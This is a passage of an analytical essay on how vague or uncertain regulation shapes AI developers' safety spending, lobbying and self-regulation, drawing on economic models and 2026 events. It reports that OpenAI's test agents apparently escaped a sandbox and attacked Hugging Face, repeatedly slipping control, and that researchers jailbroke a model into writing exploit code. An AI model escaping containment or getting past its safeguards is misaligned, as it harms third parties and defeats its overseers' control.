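The firm prefers clarity throughout, and would rather face a known standard of 59, which costs it 29, than a range of 40 to 60, which costs it 30. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use a similar argument to explain why large companies accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. A company gains nothing by beating a standard by a wide margin but loses money if it falls short.

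### Higher penalties and better detection

The table's last column gives the penalty that would make the firm act. In the vaguest case, a penalty of 51 would move it from 30 to 75. In the 40-to-60 case, raising the penalty above 40 changes nothing because the firm has already removed all its risk.

If regulators detect only some shortfalls, the firm multiplies the penalty by its chance of being caught. When they catch half, the penalty of 40 is worth only 20 to a firm that faces a range of 40 to 60, and the firm stays at 30. Doubling the penalty to 80 or catching every shortfall would bring the firm back to 60.

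A higher penalty isn't always enough to make a firm meet a demanding standard. If the range of possible standards moves up from 40–60 to 55–75, being certain of complying costs 45, so a firm facing a penalty of 40 returns to 30. The same firm would comply with a known standard of 65, the middle of that range, because doing so costs 35.

In practice a penalty often grows with the harm a company does. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed this case. Let x be the amount of risk that a firm takes, L(x) the harm it can expect to cause and F(x) the chance that a court will find x too high. If a firm that loses in court pays for all the harm, taking slightly less risk saves it

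F(x) × L′(x) + F′(x) × L(x)

for each unit of risk, where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of losing rise with risk. The first term is the saving from paying smaller damages if the firm loses. The second is the gain from being more likely to win. Society saves L′(x), the full reduction in harm.

The first term alone is too small, because the firm ignores the harm in cases it expects to win. The second term, the firm's gain from improving its chances of winning, can make up the difference or more. A vaguer standard spreads the possible rulings over a wider range, so each bit of extra care improves its chances of winning less and the second term shrinks.

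The second term is zero if a losing firm pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed. A firm that narrowly misses the standard then pays almost nothing, so it has no reason to leave a margin. Calfee and Craswell found that firms unsure of the standard always take too much risk under this rule.

This result weakens the common recommendation that if courts punish one offender in four, the penalty should be four times the harm. Where vague standards already cause over-compliance, the penalty should be a smaller multiple of the harm, possibly less than the harm itself. Companies that dislike risk lean further towards over-compliance because they will pay extra to avoid a large loss.

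Calfee and Craswell also found that companies are most likely to take too much risk when the best level of risk is close to zero. This is a problem for AI, because nobody would want the chance of a catastrophe to be much above zero. A larger possible disaster doesn't reduce this tendency in their model, because the amount of harm scales both terms equally. A frontier developer also couldn't pay for a large enough disaster, which further weakens the threat of damages.

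### Pollution below the legal limit

The theory predicts that firms will sometimes leave a margin beyond what the law requires, and pollution permits are one place to look for it. US permits cap how much of a pollutant a plant can release into a river, and many plants release much less than the cap.

Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, linked this margin to variation in discharges. A plant can't control exactly how much it releases each month, so its managers aim below the limit to avoid crossing it in a bad month. The equivalent in the worked example is a firm that knows the standard is 50 but whose actual safety level could land up to 10 units above or below its target. It would aim for 60, as it did when the standard was unclear. Calfee and Craswell noted that random errors in measuring a firm's conduct affect its incentives in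 the same way as doubt about the rule.

*Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) found that American pulp and paper mills already well within their pollution limits cut pollution further when regulators stepped up enforcement. Mills that regulators had punished often cut pollution by far more than the law required. The pattern is the same in the bell-curve version of the example, where doubling the penalty with a standard deviation of 5 raises the firm's chosen level from about 58 to about 60.

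These mills knew their limits, so the evidence supports one half of the theory, that firms leave a margin when they might miss a standard by accident. It doesn't show whether firms stop trying to comply when the standard itself is very vague. Some of the margin may also have nothing to do with the law. For example, treatment equipment comes in fixed sizes, and a system bought to remove one pollutant may remove others too.

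AI developers face vaguer standards than the mills do, and they can't measure their own safety as well as a mill can measure its waste water. A model that passes every test may still behave badly once it has millions of users, so a cautious developer would have a reason to leave a margin even if the legal threshold were exact.

### When a lawsuit sets the standard

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack its AI agents had carried out in July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the public internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days.

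California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Neither specifies how secure a sandbox must be or how closely a developer must watch its agents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta's summary of the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The court will have to decide, months after OpenAI chose its safeguards, what "proper" meant in July 2026.

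OpenAI disputes the case, saying the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the court gives weight to that reply, other labs' practice could become part of the standard. Each developer would then have to guess what its rivals were doing as well as what a judge would think.

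The suit's effect on safety spending depends partly on what a losing company would have to pay. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the conduct he objects to, and pay civil penalties. If a court took away only what a company saved by cutting corners, the threat would be weak, because the company would at worst break even. In the worked example, a firm that fell 20 units short would save 20 and hand back 20. An order that stopped a developer's testing for months would cost much more, even if its safeguards had been only slightly inadequate. That prospect gives a developer a reason to do more than it thinks the standard requires, if extra safeguards would noticeably improve its chances in court.

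Detection is also uncertain. KQED reported that Hugging Face found the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. The complaint says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If companies can keep most incidents to themselves, the expected penalty for weak safeguards is much smaller than the stated penalty.

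Officials may also pursue only the worst cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) gives several reasons why regulators with limited resources would do this, including that serious violations are easier to prove. A developer that expects this has a strong reason to avoid an attack like the one on Hugging Face but much less reason to fix smaller faults.

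Other states are testing different legal theories. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including negligence and product liability. A court could apply a different standard to each. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. An executive can't spread risk across many companies as shareholders can, so personal liability probably pushes a company further towards over-compliance.

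Standards can remain unclear even when they are written into law. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). OpenAI disputed the allegation, which came less than two months after the law took effect.

### A clear rule that is too weak

A minimum standard can lower safety even if everyone knows exactly what it is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that then adapts it, perhaps for use in hospitals. Each chooses how much safety to add, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

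In the simplest version, the developer brings the model to safety level b₀ at a cost of c₀ × b₀². The specialist raises it to b₁ at a cost of c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)². Revenue is r × b₁.

Suppose r is 20, both cost factors are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. Each earns 10 for every unit of safety in the finished product. With no regulation, each adds 5 units, because the next unit would cost more than 10. The product reaches a safety level of 10, and each company makes a profit of 100 − 25 = 75.

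Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 9, which is below the level the product would have reached anyway. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 9 even if the developer adds no safety. In that case the developer receives 90 and pays nothing, which is better than 75. The specialist does all the work at a cost of 81 and is left with a profit of 9. The product ends up at level 9 instead of 10.

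In this example, any minimum between 7.5 and 10 lowers safety. A minimum below 7.5 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it, and one above 10 raises safety.

The problem disappears if the rule covers both companies. Suppose the developer must reach 6 and the specialist 12. The product reaches 12, and each company earns 120 − 36 = 84, more than the 75 it made without a rule. Each was willing to add more safety if it could be sure the other would too, and the rule gives them that assurance.

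Laufer and colleagues assume that both companies know the rule before they start, but uncertainty about the rule can make the result worse. In the example, suppose the developer has to finish its model while the legislature is still considering the minimum of 9 for specialists, with an even chance of passing it. The developer's best choice is to add 2.5 units. If the rule passes, the product reaches 9. If it fails, the specialist adds its usual 5 and the product reaches only 7.5, so the weak rule does more damage here when it fails than when it passes.

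*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In its model, one AI provider serves several companies that compete for customers, and both the provider and the companies can pay for extra safety training. Accidents such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice cost the companies money. Competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit of its work.

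Minimum standards raise safety investment in Tsoy's model, whether the regulator sets them for the provider or for its customers. Tsoy argues that standards backfired in the earlier paper because of its simpler costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. But strict standards lower profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Both models are theoretical, so neither settles how a real minimum would work. Laufer and colleagues' result depends on whether a developer can pass safety work on to its customers. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice about bookings, because a travel company can train or filter it further. It is much less plausible for a model that can help with a cyberattack, because a small customer has neither the skill nor the access to remove that ability. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks by design, and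 the incentive it describes would be weaker for them because most victims would not be customers of anyone in the supply chain.

Weak rules that applied only to companies using AI would come closest to the case Laufer and colleagues worry about, in which regulation backfires. Current rules mostly avoid this. SB 53 applies to developers of large models, and Europe has kept its duties on general-purpose models while postponing those on high-risk uses.

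### Expected rules and safety budgets

The models treat a company as a single decision-maker, but in a real company the people who work on safety compete with other teams for money and staff. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI. They found that companies had become more aware of responsible AI and had made the work more routine, but many staff still lacked training and organisational support.

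An expected rule can help these staff win a budget, because they can tell managers that the company will need the tests and people anyway and that starting early is cheaper. Deng and colleagues urge policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to build this capacity inside companies.

This suggests how a vague rule could raise safety spending even when the worked example predicts that the firm would do nothing. A manager who can't calculate the chance of a penalty may still approve a small team to study the risk, and the company then has people whose job is to argue for more spending. Postponing a rule may have the opposite effect. Europe's delay of its high-risk duties probably weakened the position of staff who had cited the old deadline.

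The evidence for this effect is mostly self-reported. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included participants from Asia. The studies cover the AI industry in general, so they may offer little evidence about frontier developers, whose safety teams often began for other reasons.

### Are safety frameworks a margin above the minimum?

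Several frontier developers publish frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Such frameworks can look like over-compliance by companies that don't know how strict the law will become.

A firm may exceed the legal minimum for reasons other than regulatory uncertainty. The firm in the worked example would choose a safety level of 30 with no law, which already reflects every other reason it has to pay for safety. Suppose instead that its customers insisted on 55. If the law required exactly 50, an outsider would see a margin of 5 and might attribute it to regulatory uncertainty, even though the law had no effect on the firm.

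Other motives could produce the same framework. Business customers want products that won't embarrass them or leak their data. A developer's reputation affects whom it can hire and how officials treat it. Some developers' leaders believe the technology could be catastrophic, and would spend money to prevent a catastrophe even if no court or customer asked them to. Developers may also hope to discourage lawmakers from acting, which is a different aim from preparing to comply.

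These motives would lead to different spending. A company worried about courts would concentrate on what a court could examine, such as records, written procedures and public promises. A company responding to customers would work on the errors they notice. Work on dangers that neither courts nor customers would soon punish, such as the risks from a company's internal use of its own models, is better evidence that the company believes the dangers are real, though SB 53 now covers those risks too. The safety fix that preceded the return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 does little to distinguish these motives, because it came after Washington had intervened.

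Changes in the law offer a better test. If legal doubt explains why a developer exceeds the minimum, its margin should shrink when a court clarifies the standard or the threat of regulation recedes. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws could be such a test because it made some of those laws less likely to survive. But researchers would need to compare safety spending and testing before and after the order, and developers publish too little about either to allow this.

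SB 53 also makes the minimum harder to identify because it lets developers choose their own thresholds. The law sets no level of safety for a company to exceed, so a company can only promise more than its rivals or do more than it promised.

The California suit gives developers a reason to keep their promises modest. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. If that argument succeeds, a company that promised a safety level of 60 and delivered 55 could be in more trouble than one that promised 50 and delivered 50. Developers might respond by keeping their promises, or by replacing specific commitments with vague ones that are hard to enforce in court. A strict framework is therefore weak evidence of a safety margin unless outsiders can check whether the company follows it.

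## When do firms lobby or regulate themselves before a rule arrives?

The developer in the data-centre example has so far treated the chance of a strict rule as fixed, but it could also try to change that chance. It could lobby pre-emptively, spending money to block, shape or hasten a rule before officials write it, or it could raise its own standards so that fewer people see a need for a law. Both options use money that it could have spent on building, but either may benefit it more than waiting for the vote.

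### What influence is worth

The strict rule would lower the centre's value by $10 billion, so cutting the chance of the rule by one percentage point is worth $100 million to a developer that has already built. The same reduction is worth about $55 million to one that is waiting for the vote, because that developer can still drop the project.

Suppose lobbyists can only soften the strict rule, so that the centre would be worth $7 billion under it instead of $6 billion. With an even chance of the rule passing, a developer that has already built the centre gains $500 million on average. A developer that is waiting gains nothing, because it still wouldn't build under the softened rule. But bringing the vote forward by a year is worth about $270 million to the waiting developer and nothing to the one that has built.

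Companies with large irreversible commitments have the most reason to fight a strict rule, while those holding back have the most reason to ask for a quick decision. Frontier developers have reason to fight strict rules that affect their compute contracts and to seek quick decisions on models they haven't released.

Each developer is also tempted to leave the lobbying to others, since a weaker rule benefits all of them whoever paid for it.

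### Doing just enough to head off a law

Supporters of a new law must spend time and money to get it passed. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, showed that an industry can therefore prevent a law by raising its own standards until the law's extra benefit no longer justifies the campaign for it.

Suppose a law would require a safety level of 50, and the industry has voluntarily reached level V. The supporters value each unit of safety at 1, and would campaign only if

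chance of winning × (50 − V) > cost of the campaign.

If a campaign costs 18 and has a 90% chance of winning, the industry can prevent it by regulating itself to level 30. If level V costs the industry V²/100, level 30 costs 9. Doing nothing costs 22.5 on average, so the industry chooses to regulate itself.

In this case a stronger threat of regulation produces more self-regulation, whether the threat grows because campaigning for a rule becomes cheaper or because the campaign becomes more likely to succeed. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases more where membership of conservation groups, which the researchers used to measure the threat, had grown.

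Lyon and Maxwell (2004) later found an exception in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showing that an industry may regulate itself less as a law becomes more likely. The table uses their model with a low campaign cost of 4.5.

| Chance that a campaign wins | Level that would prevent it | Cost of that level | Average cost of doing nothing | Level the industry chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
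| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | 12.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 41 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 45 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 45 |

If a law has a 5% chance of passing, nobody bothers to campaign. If it has a 50% chance, the industry would have to do almost everything the law requires to prevent it, so it accepts the risk that the law will pass. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue becomes more pressing, companies may act early, stop, and then act again.

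Uncertainty about what a campaign would cost the law's supporters can also raise or lower the industry's level of self-regulation. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of winning. If its cost is equally likely to be 13.5, 18 or 22.5, the industry raises its level from 30 to 35, which is enough to prevent a campaign in all three cases. If the cost is equally likely to be 0, 4.5 or 9, the industry lowers its level from 45 to 40. Only the full 50 would deter supporters who can campaign for free, so the industry chooses a level that deters only those with the highest cost.

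Lobbying reduces the need for self-regulation in this model. If the cheap campaign cut the chance of a law from 90% to 50%, the industry would drop its voluntary standard from 45 to zero.

### Bargaining with a regulator

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered a deal between a polluter and a regulator, with legislation as the fallback. The company accepts any level of pollution reduction that costs it no more than it expects legislation to cost. The regulator accepts any level whose benefits, minus the industry's costs, are at least as large as the net benefits it expects from legislation.

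With the same costs as before, if a law requiring 50 has an even chance of passing, both sides would accept any level from about 15 to 35. At a 90% chance, the range rises to between 34 and 47. The level they agree on depends on who bargains better. A law with an even chance of passing would produce a level of 25 on average, so a voluntary deal can do better or worse than waiting for the legislature.

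A vaguer law widens the range of terms both sides would accept. If the law is equally likely to require 40 or 60 and has a 90% chance of passing, the range is about 32 to 48. This should make it easier for the two sides to agree, but outsiders will have more trouble predicting the terms.

These models take the odds of legislation as given. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), the strictness of the law and its chance of passing both depend on politics, which is closer to the situation of an industry that negotiates and lobbies at the same time.

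### Backing a rule that hurts rivals more

A company may also want a rule to pass. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided the market price rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a testing rule costs a large developer $1 per customer and its small rivals $6. If the rivals' higher costs push the price up by $2, the large developer earns an extra $1 on each customer it keeps. The price rises less when customers can easily do without the product.

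Salop and Scheffman's argument suggests how a company would respond to uncertainty about whether a rule will pass, though they didn't model that uncertainty. When a rule becomes more likely, a company that expects to gain from it has less need to lobby for its passage and more reason to try to shape its details. If the company can't tell whose costs the final text would raise most, backing the bill becomes risky and influence over the wording becomes more valuable.

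### Lobbying in Washington

Frontier developers still spend little on lobbying compared with the largest technology companies, but their spending has grown quickly. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports federal disclosures showing that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts their combined spending in the second quarter at $3.17 million. By then Anthropic had spent more in 2026 than in all of 2025. Its priorities included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

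In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though a company of its size lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Developers' lobbying increased as Congress considered more AI legislation. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms from the technology. But developers' revenue also grew quickly, so their lobbying might have increased anyway.

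These sums are tiny compared with what is at stake. In the data-centre example, $2 million, about what Anthropic spends in a quarter, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the strict rule by 0.02 percentage points. Companies would probably spend much more if they believed that more lobbying would reliably change the odds, so either extra money buys little influence or each company is hoping that others will pay.

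### Two sides in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have spent much more on elections than on lobbying, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

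Estimates of the AI industry's political spending vary because they count different things. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the industry had committed at least $265 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by a group that wants stricter campaign-finance laws, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the November election, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

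The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, but the result might still discourage other legislators from writing AI laws.

After the primaries, the committees mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from Federal Election Commission records that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from groups linked to Leading the Future, on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not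 working.

Public First and Leading the Future spent heavily against each other, so part of their spending probably cancelled out. The models above treat an industry as a single actor, which doesn't fit one whose members are paying for opposite outcomes.

### The fight over federal preemption

Companies that want a federal law to override state AI laws usually argue that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be too hard. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have all opposed state regulation on these grounds, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

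Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an order to challenge those laws in court. The White House proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, but Congress hadn't enacted it by July. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that month that the super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz were trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

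Federal preemption could change both the clarity and the strictness of the rules. A national law as demanding as California's would give companies one clear standard. A federal law that cancelled the states' rules without replacing them would also be clear for a while, but much weaker. Until the dispute over preemption is settled, it adds uncertainty, because a developer preparing for New York's law in January 2027 can't be sure the law will survive.

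### Asking for rules in June 2026

Some executives who had supported deregulation changed their position in June 2026, after the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models and limited the release of OpenAI's newest one. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Politico reporting in which executives at frontier companies called this improvised oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, saw a "real need for a formal process", according to *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

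This fits the worked example of vague standards, in which a firm preferred a strict but known standard to one it had to guess. But the executives were asking for a predictable procedure, which a company can want without wanting a strict one. A developer with a finished model it can't release also resembles the developer waiting for a vote, since both gain from a quick answer.

Companies were also afraid to press the White House for answers, in case it responded with more export controls. One adviser to several frontier developers told Politico that the industry seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Companies may therefore have wanted clearer rules more than their lobbying suggests.

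### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to establish:

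- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

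The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a voluntary standard prevents a law because companies can't reverse it once they have paid for it. But a signatory to the accord could dismiss its auditor next year, so a well-informed campaigner should give the accord little weight until the audits exist. Real people may be less demanding. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict rules, especially when every company in the industry joined.

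Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, offers another explanation for such deals, arguing that governments use weak voluntary agreements when political opposition rules out anything stronger. In this case, much of the opposition came from the president. The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

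The accord didn't stop California from suing OpenAI seven weeks later, and a court hearing such a case could even use the accord against a signatory. If most large developers hire outside auditors, one that doesn't may find it harder to argue that its safeguards were proper.

### Proposals for joint limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

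Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's uncertainty about the next word is the same as if there were eight equally likely choices. Better models score lower, so a limit would require companies to show their safeguards before going below a set score.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, which can make it much better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

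According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is below SB 53's threshold, so a rule that relied on training compute alone could miss some of the most capable models.

An agreed limit would slow every lab at once, as the common rule does in Gan's race model. But the companies would need to check on each other, and agreements between competitors to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Gold reported in October that AI labs were discussing antitrust in Washington.

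### Why do companies make these moves?

The accord is the easiest of these moves to explain as an attempt to head off a law, because it gave the companies credit for acting and imposed no penalties. A good test is whether its signatories would support a bill that wrote the four layers into law. Companies that meant to keep their promises would lose little by supporting the bill, so opposition would suggest that they signed to avoid regulation. De Bettignies and Robinson describe a less obvious combination, in which companies lobby for poor rules and then profit from looking like good citizens under them. To detect this, researchers would have to compare a company's public promises with its lobbyists' private requests.

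The requests for a formal process in June look more like an attempt to get certainty. If that was the motive, the companies would probably accept a national law as strict as the toughest state law, because it would still give them one standard. If they support preemption only when the national law is weak, that would suggest they want lighter rules.

The evidence that companies support rules to gain an advantage over competitors is mixed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill, but the law's heavier duties exempt small developers, so it is poorly suited to keeping start-ups out. It could still hurt large rivals that had done less safety work. Anthropic's interest in export controls is consistent with wanting to hold back Chinese competitors, but also with the national security concerns it cites. In the debate over joint limits, it would help to know how each company scores on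 its preferred measure, because a company that backs a limit it would hit before its rivals is unlikely to be seeking an advantage.

Sincere concern is the hardest motive to establish because companies would often act the same way for other reasons. It becomes more believable when a company makes sacrifices that no court, customer or competitor forces on it. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might be costly, but Basu noted that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Stopping at a limit while rivals continued, or keeping safeguards after the threat of regulation had passed, would be much stronger evidence.

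A company may have more than one motive, or even more than one position. Brockman helped fund the campaign for light regulation, signed the accord and then proposed joint limits. He may prefer rules that the industry writes, or he may have changed his mind after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Internal messages written before each decision would help distinguish these explanations, and California's lawsuit may bring some of those messages into court.

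## What happened when Washington had a released model withdrawn in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. Ten days before that, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI. The case is a useful test of the theories because Anthropic could not have predicted the withdrawal from any published rule, and because OpenAI was about to release a comparable model and had time to react.

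### The voluntary order of 2 June

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review process for frontier models. They would build a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. Under one clause, nothing in this section of the order authorised compulsory licences or permits.

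The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump pulled the May draft hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to the legal site Just Security.

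Even a voluntary period could affect release dates. Skadden's client note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their timetables should allow for the 30 days. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits unless Congress passed a new law or officials invoked an existing one, which the order didn't do. Ten days later the Commerce Department invoked an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act.

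### Three days on the market

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. On 1 June, it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, which "gives us the option to go public" once regulators had reviewed it (Anthropic, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against hackers. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It had also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

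The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known US use of export controls in this way.

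### Why the government acted

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration feared hostile actors could do the same.

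Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells rival models. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes analysts who suspected a commercial motive, and notes reports that Amazon went to Anthropic before it went to the White House. This jailbreak was found by a competitor rather than a regulator, which suggests that the chance of a model's flaws being exposed depends partly on who else would gain from exposing them.

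Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the test result, but dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code.

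### The return of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often in routine coding.

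The Commerce Department lifted its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for official research.

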